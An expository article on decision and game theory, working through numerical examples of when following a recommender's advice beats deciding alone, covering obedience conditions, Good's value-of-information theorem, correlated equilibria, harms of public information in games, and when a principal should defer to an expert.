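# When following a recommendation raises a decision maker's expected utility

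## The decision, the recommender and the baseline

In decision theory and game theory, the value of a recommendation is the difference it makes to the expected utility of whoever acts on it. A patient can choose a treatment herself or take the one her doctor recommends, a driver can choose her own road or follow the navigation system, and a firm can invest on its own judgement or on a ministry's advice. The advisor usually knows something the decision maker does not, but may also be badly informed, start from different beliefs, or have different goals. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out when following the advice leaves the decision maker at least as well off, on average, as deciding for herself. The answer depends on a few premises that people rarely state when they discuss good advice.

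The *principal* is the decision maker, the person or system that takes the action and whose expected utility is at issue. The *recommender* is the advisor, who names an action. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) survey how an informed party can steer others by choosing what to tell them. They note that earlier papers called that party a sender, a mediator, a mechanism designer and even a principal, so "principal" in the literature can mean either the decision maker or the advisor.

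### A decision under uncertainty

The principal chooses one *action* from a list. How well it turns out depends on the *state*, a fact about the world that she cannot see when she chooses. Her *utility* u(a, ω) is a number for how good action a is for her in state ω, and her *prior* gives each state a probability before any advice arrives. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility over the states, weighted by their probabilities. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a judge who can convict or acquit a defendant, who is either guilty or innocent. She gets utility 1 for the just verdict and 0 for the unjust one, and her prior probability of guilt is 0.3. Convicting has an expected utility of 0.3 and acquitting 0.7, so without further information she acquits.

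Suppose the state is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The principal chooses 1 or 0, and earns 1 if her choice matches the state and nothing if it doesn't. *Deciding alone* means taking the action that is best under the prior. Here that is action 0, which earns an expected 0.7. In general, deciding alone earns an expected payoff equal to the maximum over actions a of Σ μ(ω)u(a, ω), where μ is the prior, u is the principal's utility and the sum runs over the states ω. This is the *baseline* that a recommender has to beat.

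A decision maker's baseline can be high even without advice. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend the matching problem to a string of bits that an AI agent can see and a human user has to guess, with one point for each correct bit. A bit that is 1 with probability p adds the larger of p and 1 − p to the user's baseline, so two bits with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 give her 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 points out of 2. A recommender, however well informed and well meaning, can add at most the expected value of perfect information to this baseline. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines that value as the expected payoff of choosing after learning the state minus that of choosing before. For the bit with probability 0.3, it is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

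### The recommender's rule

A *recommendation rule* gives the probability that the recommender names each action in each state. For example, a recommender who is right 80% of the time in either state names action 1 with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0, and names action 0 the rest of the time. The recommender need not know the state. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who cannot tell what disease a patient has but can choose a test whose result depends on the disease. The advice need not be an instruction either. If a lab result or a star rating leads the principal to some action, we can relabel it as a recommendation of that action.

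*Commitment* means that the recommender fixes the rule before he learns the state, and that the principal knows which rule he has fixed. The order is then rule, state, recommendation, action, payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow give as examples schools that adopt a coarse grading policy, agencies that settle on a procedure for scoring hospitals, and drug trials whose sponsors must register the design before gathering data. Without commitment, the recommender sees the state before choosing what to recommend, and the principal must infer the rule from what she knows of his motives.

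A *common prior* is a single probability distribution over the states that both parties hold before either learns anything. In the matching example, both assign probability 0.3 to state 1. Two doctors who start with different beliefs about how common a disease is have no common prior, so they may draw different conclusions from the same test result even if both reason correctly.

### Three things to do with advice

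The principal can ignore the recommendation and decide alone. She can *follow* it, which means taking whatever action the recommender names without reevaluating it. Or she can *reconsider*, which means using Bayes' rule to update her prior to a *posterior* given the recommendation, then taking the action that has the highest expected utility under that posterior. Much confusion about advice comes from proving a result about reconsidering and then claiming that it also holds for following.

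We can keep them apart by treating a policy, as Iskandar does, as a function from the recommendation the principal hears to the action she takes. Deciding alone is a constant function, following copies the recommendation into the action, and reconsidering picks the best of all the functions. With two possible recommendations and two actions, there are only four functions: always 0, always 1, follow the recommendation, and do the opposite. If the recommender is right with probability q in either state, following earns 0.3q + 0.7q = q. The four functions therefore earn 0.7, 0.3, q and 1 − q, and a principal who reconsiders gets the largest of these.

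| Recommender's accuracy | Deciding alone | Following | Reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Following the recommender with 80% accuracy raises her payoff to 0.8. Following the one with 60% accuracy lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6, even though he is right more often than not. If she reconsiders after hearing him, she takes action 0 whatever he recommends and keeps her 0.7. Following a recommender who is wrong four times in five would give her only 0.2, but if she reconsiders, he is as useful as the one with 80% accuracy, because she can do the opposite of what he recommends.

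Bayes' rule gives the exact dividing line. Suppose he names action 1. The probability that the state is 1 and he names 1 is 0.3q, and the probability that the state is 0 and he names 1 all the same is 0.7(1 − q). Her posterior for state 1 is therefore

0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)).

At q = 0.8 the posterior is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so action 1 is now the better choice. At q = 0.6 it is 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39, which is above her prior of 0.30 but still below one half, so action 0 remains better. The posterior reaches one half when 0.3q = 0.7(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. If he recommends action 0, which she would have chosen anyway, it remains the best choice as long as q is at least 0.3. Following his recommendations therefore raises her expected utility if and only if his accuracy exceeds 0.7, the accuracy of her own unaided guess. At exactly 0.7, following him makes no difference to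 her expected utility.

Few real recommenders are equally reliable in both states. For tests, clinicians use the hit rate, which Vrieze gives in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* as the base rate times the chance of a correct call in state 1, plus (one minus the base rate) times the chance of a correct call in state 0. With a base rate of 0.3, the baseline is 0.7. A recommender who catches only half of the 1s but gets 90% of the 0s right scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78 and is worth following. One who catches 90% of the 1s but gets only 60% of the 0s right scores 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69, just under the baseline, although many people would trust him more. Clinical psychologists have known about this problem since the 1950s, when Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, asked whether a test yields more correct decisions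 than the base rates would on their own. If one patient in twenty has a condition, for example, calling everybody healthy is right 95% of the time.

The payoffs need not be ones and zeros either. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a bettor who can stake a dollar on a horse called Red Rum, to win or lose a dollar, and who can listen to a free tip first. Not betting is worth nothing. If the horse has a 0.3 chance of winning and the tipster has the accuracies used above, betting as an 80% tipster says gains ten cents on average (0.24 − 0.14), and betting as a 60% tipster says loses ten cents (0.18 − 0.28). These are the same gains and losses as in the matching example, because only the differences in utility between actions count. Ahmed and Salow also stress that such gains are gains in expectation, since any particular tip may be wrong.

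Results about advice compare different pairs of policies. The classic theorem on the value of information compares reconsidering with deciding alone. Research on persuasion compares following with deciding alone, under rules that a principal who reconsidered would follow anyway. A principal who hands the decision over, as a board does to a manager, gives up the chance to reconsider, so the comparison is between following whatever the recommender picks and deciding alone. The comparison is the same when the recommender shares the principal's goals but not her beliefs, and when her utility is uncertain or differs from user to user. When priors are wrong, the policies stay the same but the probabilities used to score them change. When advice is repeated over many rounds, the usual measure is *regret*, which is how much more utility the best fixed way of acting would have given the principal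 than what she actually did. For a platform that experiments on a stream of users, the comparison is between following and what each user would do with the information she has when her turn comes.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theory starts from a guarantee with two halves. Reconsidering never takes the principal's expected utility below the baseline. Following does not either, provided that the rule is *obedient*, meaning that each recommended action is best for her once she has heard it, since following and reconsidering then come to the same thing. The half about reconsidering usually carries the name of the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The premises are these:

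- The principal knows her own utility, and it stays fixed.
- She knows the recommendation rule, and she updates on what she hears by Bayes' rule.
- Her prior is the right one to judge by.
- Advice changes nothing else in the problem. It costs her nothing, and it alters neither the probabilities of the states nor what an action is worth in a given state.

The list does not include the recommender's goals or the common prior. The standard model of persuasion includes both. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) describes that model as assuming that the states, actions, messages, prior and both parties' utilities are common knowledge, that the rule is public and binding, and that only the state is hidden from the principal. The extra assumptions help to predict which rule the recommender will pick, but a principal who already knows the rule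 can compute its value to her without knowing why he chose it.

Small changes to the matching example are enough to violate the first three premises. If matching state 1 is worth 2 to her but she believes it is worth 1, she ignores the 60% recommender and earns 0.7, when following him would have earned 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.78. If she believes a recommender is 80% accurate when he is 60% accurate, she follows him and her expected utility drops from 0.7 to 0.6. If state 1 has probability 0.1 but she believes it has probability 0.3, following the 80% recommender still earns her 0.8, but always choosing 0 would have earned 0.9. She was right to follow him by her own prior, but an observer with more accurate probabilities can see that doing so lowered her expected utility by 0.1. The guarantee holds relative to a prior, so any statement of it must specify whose prior is used.

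The updating requirement can be relaxed somewhat. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's argument to a decision maker who is uncertain of what she has learned.

Some counterexamples to the fourth premise are ordinary. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first look up who the villain is. The information is free and accurate, but it would spoil the novel. His other cases involve predictors. In one, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes the principal would take without advice and has put a dollar in that box, so deciding alone earns her a dollar for certain. Somebody then gives her a note that names the box with the money, and she thinks the note is 90% likely to be true. If she reads it, she will follow it, and her expected payoff will fall to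 90 cents. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. The note is good advice by any ordinary standard, but it does harm because her unadvised choice already matched the location of the money. Such dependence between choices and states is common in games, where other players respond to what she does or is likely to do. For that reason, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the independence of states from acts among the requirements of Good's theorem.

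Ahmed and Salow add a failure that involves perception. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point to any of 60 positions, and she can place it only to within one position either side. She may bet that the position is odd or that it is even, at 60 cents for a chance at a dollar. If the hand is at 53, her evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two of which are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so she would have done better not to look. The case depends on the disputed claim that she can have this evidence without knowing exactly what it is. A recommender who names an action in plain words mostly avoids the difficulty, because the principal knows whether she heard 1 or 0.

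## The obedience condition and the guarantee it gives

A recommendation rule is *obedient* if the principal, once she has heard which action the recommender names, can never expect to do better by taking another. In symbols, for every action a that he sometimes names and every alternative b,

E[u(a) | he names a] ≥ E[u(b) | he names a],

where each side is an average over the states under her posterior. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent test that needs no posteriors. Write π(a | ω) for the probability that he names a in state ω, and multiply both sides by the overall probability that he names a:

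Σ μ(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0,

with the sum running over the states. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023), a paper on recommending routes through a congested network, points out that this form also covers actions the recommender never names, since every term is then zero and the inequality holds trivially.

In the matching example, where state 1 has probability 0.3, a recommender with 80% accuracy passes this test because the sum is 0.10 when he recommends action 1 and 0.50 when he recommends action 0. A recommender with 60% accuracy fails because his sum for action 1 is −0.10.

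### The proof and the size of the gain

Let b* be the action that is best under the prior. Obedience rules out a better alternative of any kind, so in particular it rules out b*. Whichever action a he names,

E[u(a) | he names a] ≥ E[u(b*) | he names a].

We multiply each of these inequalities by P(a), the probability that he names a, and add them up. The left side becomes the expected utility of following the recommendations. The right side always uses the action b*, so averaging its conditional expected utilities over the recommendations gives its expected utility under the prior, which is the baseline. Following an obedient rule therefore gives at least as much expected utility as deciding alone.

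Subtracting one side from the other gives the size of the gain:

gain = Σ P(a) { E[u(a) | he names a] − E[u(b*) | he names a] },

where the sum runs over recommendations. The term for b* itself is always zero, and under an obedient rule no term is negative. The gain is therefore strictly positive exactly when he sometimes names an action that is strictly better than b* given that he has named it. For the recommender with 80% accuracy, b* is action 0, and the whole gain of 0.10 comes from the occasions on which he names action 1. A recommender who only ever confirms what she would have done anyway adds nothing, however much his advice raises her confidence.

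The principal does not have to update her beliefs to get this gain. Someone else can check the inequalities for her, as long as they use her prior and her utility. Reconsidering requires more of her. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms notes that the standard theorem on free information assumes a decision maker who is certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best action. He gives two exceptions: a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into her brain that will make her update on the opposite of what she observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst action available. Either would be better off following an obedient rule, if they were able to follow it.

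### Following can pay without obedience

The proof requires only that the recommended action do at least as well as b* on average. Obedience is therefore a stronger condition than the guarantee requires. Whether the difference matters depends on how many actions there are.

With two actions, following the recommendation is at least as good as deciding alone if and only if the rule is obedient. Call the actions 0 and 1, and compare following with always taking 0. The two policies differ only when the recommendation is 1, so following is at least as good if and only if 1 has at least as high an expected utility as 0 given that recommendation, which is the obedience inequality for action 1. Similarly, following is at least as good as always taking 1 if and only if the obedience inequality for action 0 holds. Deciding alone gives the expected utility of the better constant policy, so following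 matches or beats it exactly when both inequalities hold.

Now suppose there are four equally likely states and four actions, both numbered 1 to 4. The principal earns 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The recommender names 1 and 2 correctly but swaps 3 and 4. The table gives the probability of each recommendation multiplied by the payoff from each action she might take after hearing it.

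| He names | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Her expected utility is 1/4 if she decides alone (the sum of the column she chooses) and 1/2 if she follows the recommendations (the sum of the diagonal). Following doubles her expected utility, but the rule is not obedient, because when she hears "3" the state is certainly 4 and she should take action 4. If she reconsiders after each recommendation, she takes the largest number in each row, and her expected utility rises to 1.

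The gain formula still holds, but its terms can be negative. All four actions are tied under the prior, so we can take b* to be action 3. Following the recommender gains 1/4 when he names 1, 1/4 when he names 2, and nothing when he names 3. It loses 1/4 when he names 4, because the state is then 3 and b* would have been right. The total gain is 1/4. A principal would therefore accept this recommender if she had to hand over the decision in advance, but would overrule him half the time if she could change her mind after hearing him.

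A similar guarantee holds for rules that are only nearly obedient. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) uses a relaxed condition under which a player loses at most a small amount ε by following a recommendation. If that bound holds after every recommendation, averaging as before shows that following earns at least the baseline minus ε. A bound on the average loss, taken before she hears any recommendation, is much more permissive. A recommendation that lowers her expected utility by 10 but comes up once in a thousand times adds only 0.01 to the average loss, although nobody who understood it would follow it.

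### Free information

The same kind of table proves the theorem usually credited to Good. It has a row for each thing the principal might learn and a column for each action. Deciding alone gives her the largest column total. Reconsidering gives her the sum of the largest entries in each row, which can't be smaller, because each row's largest entry is at least as big as the entry in any column she might have chosen. Skyrms gives this proof in symbols, by exchanging the order of summing and taking the maximum, and credits Leonard Savage with a form of the theorem in 1954, thirteen years before Good's paper. Obedience also requires the diagonal entry to be the largest in its row. Following then gives the same total as reconsidering, so the guarantee for following is a special case of Good's theorem.

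A graph shows why some information is worthless. Let p be the principal's probability for state 1 in the matching example. Her best action earns the larger of p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, this payoff forms a V with its lowest point at p = 1/2. The recommender with 80% accuracy moves her from p = 0.3 to either 0.63 or 0.10, which lie on different arms of the V. At p = 0.3, the straight line joining those two points on the V has a height of 0.8, while the V has a height of 0.7, and the difference of 0.1 is her gain. The recommender with 60% accuracy moves her to 0.39 or 0.22. Both lie on the left arm, so the line joining them runs along the V and she gains nothing.

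Learning the state moves her probability to 0 or 1, where the V has height 1, so the most she can gain is 1 − max(p, 1 − p). Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, use this expression to show that learning the state is most valuable to someone who thinks both states equally likely. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey drew a similar curve in the 1920s for a decision maker who can adjust her action continuously. That curve bends everywhere, so any evidence that bears on the question has some positive value. Here the decision maker has only two actions, so the V has straight arms, and evidence too weak to change her choice has no value.

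A long consultation might leave her with a new probability for state 1 but no particular fact she could point to. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if she trusts the process in advance, meaning that her present probability for state 1, conditional on ending up with a given probability for it, equals that probability. Her possible later probabilities then average out to her present one. Because the curve is convex, she expects to do at least as well by deciding after the consultation as by deciding now.

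The theorem depends on how the decision maker evaluates her actions. Good's proof averages over states with probabilities that don't depend on what she does. In *evidential decision theory*, she counts her own choice as evidence about the state, and Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem to show that she may then turn down free information. A psychologist has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the subject would also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. The subject may look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential decision theorist foresees that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Taking both is evidence now that the opaque box is empty, so she presumably declines to look. Skyrms regards at least one version of causal decision theory as a reformulation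 of Savage's theory, the setting in which Good's proof works.

### Better information and simpler advice

Good's theorem compares some information with none. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that information source A is at least as good as source B for everybody, whatever their utilities and priors, if and only if someone with access to A could imitate B by adding noise, which economists call *garbling*. For example, reversing each of the 80% recommender's recommendations with probability one third produces recommendations that are right 60% of the time in either state, so no one who reconsiders can prefer the 60% recommender.

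Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Compare a cautious recommender, who catches half of the 1s and gets 90% of the 0s right, with an eager one, who catches 90% of the 1s and gets 60% of the 0s right. Neither can imitate the other. With equal stakes, the principal should follow the cautious one and ignore the eager one, given their hit rates. If matching state 1 is worth 5 instead of 1, she would take action 1 without advice and earn 1.5. The cautious recommender's advice would not change her action, while following the eager one would earn her 0.3 × 0.9 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.77.

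Blackwell's ordering ranks recommenders by how useful they are to someone who chooses the best action in light of each recommendation, so it can mislead someone who only follows. It ranks a recommender who is right 20% of the time equal to one who is right 80% of the time and above one who is right 60% of the time, but following the 20% recommender gives the lowest expected utility of the three.

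Relabelling the signals fixes this. If the principal responds as well as she can to some source of information, we can replace each signal with the name of the action she would take after it. Several signals may then share a name, but an action that was best after each of them is also best on average over all of them. The new rule is therefore obedient, and following it gives her the same expected utility as responding to the original signals. This is the single-person case of the *revelation principle*, associated with Roger Myerson. Relabelling turns the 20% recommender into one who is right 80% of the time, corrects the swap of 3 and 4 in the four-state example, and reduces the 60% recommender to one who always names 0. In *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, the principle lets the designer of a traffic information system search only among rules from which no driver wants to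 deviate.

The obedience inequalities can also be used to test past behaviour. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes the joint distributions of actions and states that satisfy the inequalities and agree with the prior. These distributions, known as *Bayes correlated equilibria*, are the outcomes that rational play could produce under some information structure. An observer who knows only how often each action occurred in each state can therefore check whether any source of information would have led a rational principal to behave that way. No source would have led a rational principal to take action 3 whenever the state was 4 and action 4 whenever it was 3.

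### Recommendations to several people

When a recommender advises several people whose payoffs depend on one another's actions, each must consider what the others will do with their advice. Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* (1974) applies the obedience condition to this case. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player, after hearing her part, does best to play it, assuming the others play theirs.

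Whitmeyer (2026) uses such a case in *What it is to Obey*, based on an earlier game of Ray's. Two players each choose x or y. If they choose differently, the one who chose x gets 7 and the one who chose y gets 2. If both choose y they get 5 each, and if both choose x they get 4/3 each. With probability 7/8 the mediator recommends x to one player and y to the other, with each player equally likely to be told x. With probability 1/8 the mediator recommends x to both. A player who hears y knows that the other has heard x, so she earns 2 by complying and 4/3 otherwise. A player who hears x believes the other has heard y with probability 7/9, so she expects about 5.74 from complying and 4.33 otherwise. Complying is better in both cases, so the rule is obedient. Following it earns each player 4.10 on average, compared with 3.81 from the best fixed action against an opponent who follows it.

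The guarantee thus holds for each player if the other obeys. But Whitmeyer points out that the same mediator supports a second equilibrium, in which both players always do the opposite of what it recommends. They earn about 4.56 each this way, more than by obeying. The obedience condition does not determine which equilibrium they will play.

This weakens the revelation principle in games. In Whitmeyer's second example, each of two players has a target action. One of them, chosen at random, does best to hit her target whatever the other does. The other does best to hit his target if she hits hers, and to miss if she misses. If the mediator tells them only their targets, neither knows which role they have, and there are two equilibria, one in which both hit and one in which both miss. If he also tells them their roles, the first player will hit, so the second will too, and this is the only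 equilibrium. Reducing the information to instructions therefore adds an equilibrium in which both players disobey. Whitmeyer proves that, when players are uncertain about the state, a designer can safely restrict himself to obedient instructions in every game if and only if he judges each rule by his favourite equilibrium. When there is no uncertainty about the state, a designer who judges by the worst equilibrium can also restrict himself to obedient instructions, because players can always ignore the mediator and play an equilibrium of the original game.

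When the mediator relies on the players' reports for his information, they need a reason to tell him the truth as well as a reason to obey. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) contrasts this case, the *communication equilibrium* of Myerson and Françoise Forges, with Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator acts as if he already knew everything relevant.

In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker concept than Aumann's, now called *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Each player chooses, before hearing the mediator's instructions, whether to commit to following them or to play a fixed action. In equilibrium, committing is at least as good as any fixed action if the others commit too. Players who commit cannot reconsider after hearing their instructions, as they can in Aumann's concept. The recommender who swaps 3 and 4 meets the coarse condition for one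 player but not Aumann's. If each player has only two actions, the two concepts coincide, by the argument given above for a single principal. The same distinction separates two measures of regret for repeated advice.

### When the advice changes what others do

In each of these games, the guarantee compares following one's own advice with ignoring it while the other players behave as before. It doesn't compare having a recommender with having none. The two comparisons are the same for a single decision maker facing nature, because the weather doesn't react to the forecast, but they can differ in a game because other people do react.

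Suppose one farmer has land on a hill and another has land in a valley. In a wet year the hill yields 49 sacks of grain and the valley yields 1, and in a dry year the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with. Without a forecast, they agree before the season to share the harvest equally, so each gets 25 sacks for certain and a utility of 5. Now suppose that before they can sign, a forecaster publicly announces the coming weather, for free and with perfect accuracy. The farmer who will have the good harvest then refuses to share it. Each farmer now gets 49 sacks half the time and 1 sack the other half, so both farmers' expected utility falls from 5 to (7 + 1)/2 = 4.

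Neither farmer can avoid this loss by ignoring the advice. A farmer who is always willing to sign will share his good harvests and get no help with his bad ones, so his expected utility is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Following the advice "sign only if your harvest will fail" gives him 4, which is better, as guaranteed, but still less than the 5 he would have had if the forecaster had kept quiet.

The example follows Hirshleifer (1971), who concluded in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that risk-averse traders would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the state before the market opens. In his own numerical example, however, the community should pay nothing to learn the state, although one person could gain by learning it privately. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 later, depending on the state. A person who privately learns the state can trade at the old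 prices and raise her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if she also speculates on the price change. If everyone learns the state, prices adjust at once, nobody can gain from trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

The harm depends on timing and on what people can do with the information. If the farmers sign before the forecaster speaks, the contract stands and each keeps his 5. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic, and found that traders who have already settled their positions have no reason to want or fear neutral public news. He also showed that public information is valuable where people can use it to produce more, for example by investing in the crop that the coming weather will favour. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model, where public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but restricts the trades that would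 have let them share the risk. Where sharing risk through the market protects people better, even free and precise information is socially undesirable.

This can also happen without a market. Suppose a card is equally likely to be red or black, and two players name a colour aloud, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the colour the first did not, and each has an expected payoff of $3. If both see the card, both name its true colour and get $2. The table also covers the cases in which only one player sees the card.

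| Who sees the card | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Second player only | $1 | $4 |
| First player only, and the second knows this | $2 | $2 |
| First player only, in secret | $6 | $0 |

If the first player sees the card and the second knows it, the second copies her, and the first ends up a dollar worse off. If the first sees it in secret, the second still names the other colour, and the first collects the full $6. Similarly, if the hill farmer secretly learns the weather, he signs only when his own harvest will fail, and his expected utility rises to (7 + 5)/2 = 6. If the valley farmer knows that the hill farmer has heard the forecast, the hill farmer's willingness to sign reveals that his harvest will fail, so there is no deal and his expected utility returns to 4.

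Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, used this kind of distinction to defend the principle that information does not hurt the person who receives it. He argued that the usual counterexamples compare the equilibria of two different games. He set both situations within one larger game and showed that if only one player receives finer information, she can't be worse off in equilibrium. This fits Good's theorem, because if nobody else reacts to what she has learned, she can treat the other players as part of nature. In practice, however, people often do find out who has been advised.

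When other players find out that a player has gained information, theory alone settles little about who benefits. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, found examples in which information helps both players, helps only the player who gets it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. The only exception they make, with conditions, is for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a player's equilibrium payoff is the amount she can secure whatever her opponent does. More information gives her new strategies and takes none away, so that amount can't fall.

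Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, found that information can hurt a player even in games with only one equilibrium, so the harm need not come from switching between equilibria. In their games the better-informed player can earn less than his rival, because he knows more about the state but may be less sure what the rival will do. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, observe that where the first mover has an advantage, seeing his move hurts the second mover. In Whitmeyer's game of x and y, a first mover whose choice is visible takes x and leaves the other player with 2. If they moved at the same time and both randomised, each would expect 2.75.

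People seem to understand that visible ignorance can make another player more cooperative. In the laboratory experiment *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, paired participants could choose whether to learn, for free, which of two games they were about to play, and each heard the other's choice before play began. Some declined, and their behaviour fitted this prediction. An advisor who wants people to use his information may therefore have to ensure that they benefit from looking at it. Taneva and Wiseman (2022) model this choice in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* by letting players decide publicly, before the game, whether to look at their signals. An outsider can also exploit the way players react to what others know. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study a "maven" who holds relevant information but does not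 play, and measure his power by the set of outcomes that he can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to pass on.

More information is good for everyone in one broad class of games. *Positive value of information in games* describes these as the games in which, given the information available, a single outcome is best for all the players at once. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. The condition is also necessary in the sense that, for any set of feasible payoffs (formally, a convex polyhedron) with no such outcome, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information.

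## Recommenders who share the principal's goals but not her beliefs

The recommenders so far followed rules that the principal could write down. An expert who shares her goals but has his own beliefs instead takes the action with the highest expected utility by his own probabilities, which she may not know. She may also have to hand over the decision before she knows what it will be about, as people do when they sign a power of attorney. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact condition for when she should prefer his choice to her own in every decision she could face.

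### Valuing an expert

A *probability frame* describes the principal's uncertainty about what the expert believes. It consists of a finite set of states, her own probabilities for them, and, for each state, the probabilities the expert would hold in that state. Each state therefore specifies both the facts that matter to the decision and what the expert thinks about them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, a and b, which the principal thinks equally likely.

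| Actual state | Expert's probability for a | Expert's probability for b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The principal must choose between a bet that wins 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and a second bet with the payoffs reversed. By her own probabilities, each bet has an expected payoff of 0. In state a, the expert expects 0.6 from the first bet and −0.6 from the second, so he recommends the first. In state b, he expects −0.8 and 0.8, so he recommends the second. The bet he recommends wins in both states, so following him earns her 1 for certain.

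The principal *values* an expert if, by her own probabilities, following him is at least as good as deciding alone in every decision problem. A decision problem is any finite list of actions with any payoffs, so one favourable bet doesn't establish that she values him. Suppose she can refuse a bet without loss, and the bet wins 1 in state a but loses an amount that varies in state b. The last column shows what she would earn if she could learn the expert's probabilities and then reconsider.

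| Loss in state b | Deciding alone | Following | Reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the loss is 5, the expert refuses the bet even in state a, because he is only 80% sure that the state is a. But the principal would also have refused if she had decided alone, so his caution leaves her no worse off.

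Following the expert would lower her expected utility if she started out more confident. A principal who assigns probability 0.9 to state a expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the bet with a loss of 5. The expert refuses that bet in both states, so following him earns her nothing. She therefore doesn't value him, even though his probabilities are the same as before.

### Total trust

The condition that Dorst and colleagues found concerns the expert's estimates. Let X be any quantity that depends on the state, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet. Write E(X) for the expert's expected value of X, whatever it may be, and E_π(X) for the principal's. She *totally trusts* him if, for every quantity X and every number t,

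E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

A principal totally trusts an expert if, whenever she learns that he expects a quantity X to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. Applying this condition to −X shows that whenever she learns that he expects X to be at most t, she does too. The theorem is that a principal values an expert if and only if she totally trusts him.

An overconfident expert shows why the principal needs total trust. Suppose the expert sometimes gives a claim a probability of 0.99, and her own probability on hearing this would be only 0.6. He can accept or refuse, on her behalf, a bet that wins 1 if the claim is true and loses 9 if it is false. He expects a gain of 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90, so he accepts. She expects 0.6 − 3.6 = −3. If he says 0.99 one time in ten and otherwise refuses the bet, following him lowers her expected utility by 0.3 compared with never betting. If the stakes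 were even, she would expect to gain by following him, since she would still think the claim more likely true than false. An expert can thus be useful at some odds and harmful at others, and a principal who hands over every decision can't limit him to the odds at which he is useful.

The same construction works for any failure of total trust. Suppose that, given that the expert expects X to be at least t, she expects X to be only m, which is less than t. Let the choice be between X and a fixed sum s, where s is slightly below t but above m and above any lower estimate he might have. He takes X exactly when he expects it to be at least t. In those cases she expects m, which is less than s, and in all others she gets s. She therefore expects to do better by taking s every time, so she doesn't value him. This proves one direction of the theorem.

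For the other direction, suppose she totally trusts him and yet, in some decision problem, expects a fixed action to do better than following him. She then expects the utility of the fixed action minus the utility of following him to be positive. In at least one state, he must also expect this difference to be positive, because if he never did, total trust would require her to expect it to be zero or less. An expert can expect a fixed action to beat his own choices if he is unsure what his own probabilities are, and so unsure what he will choose.

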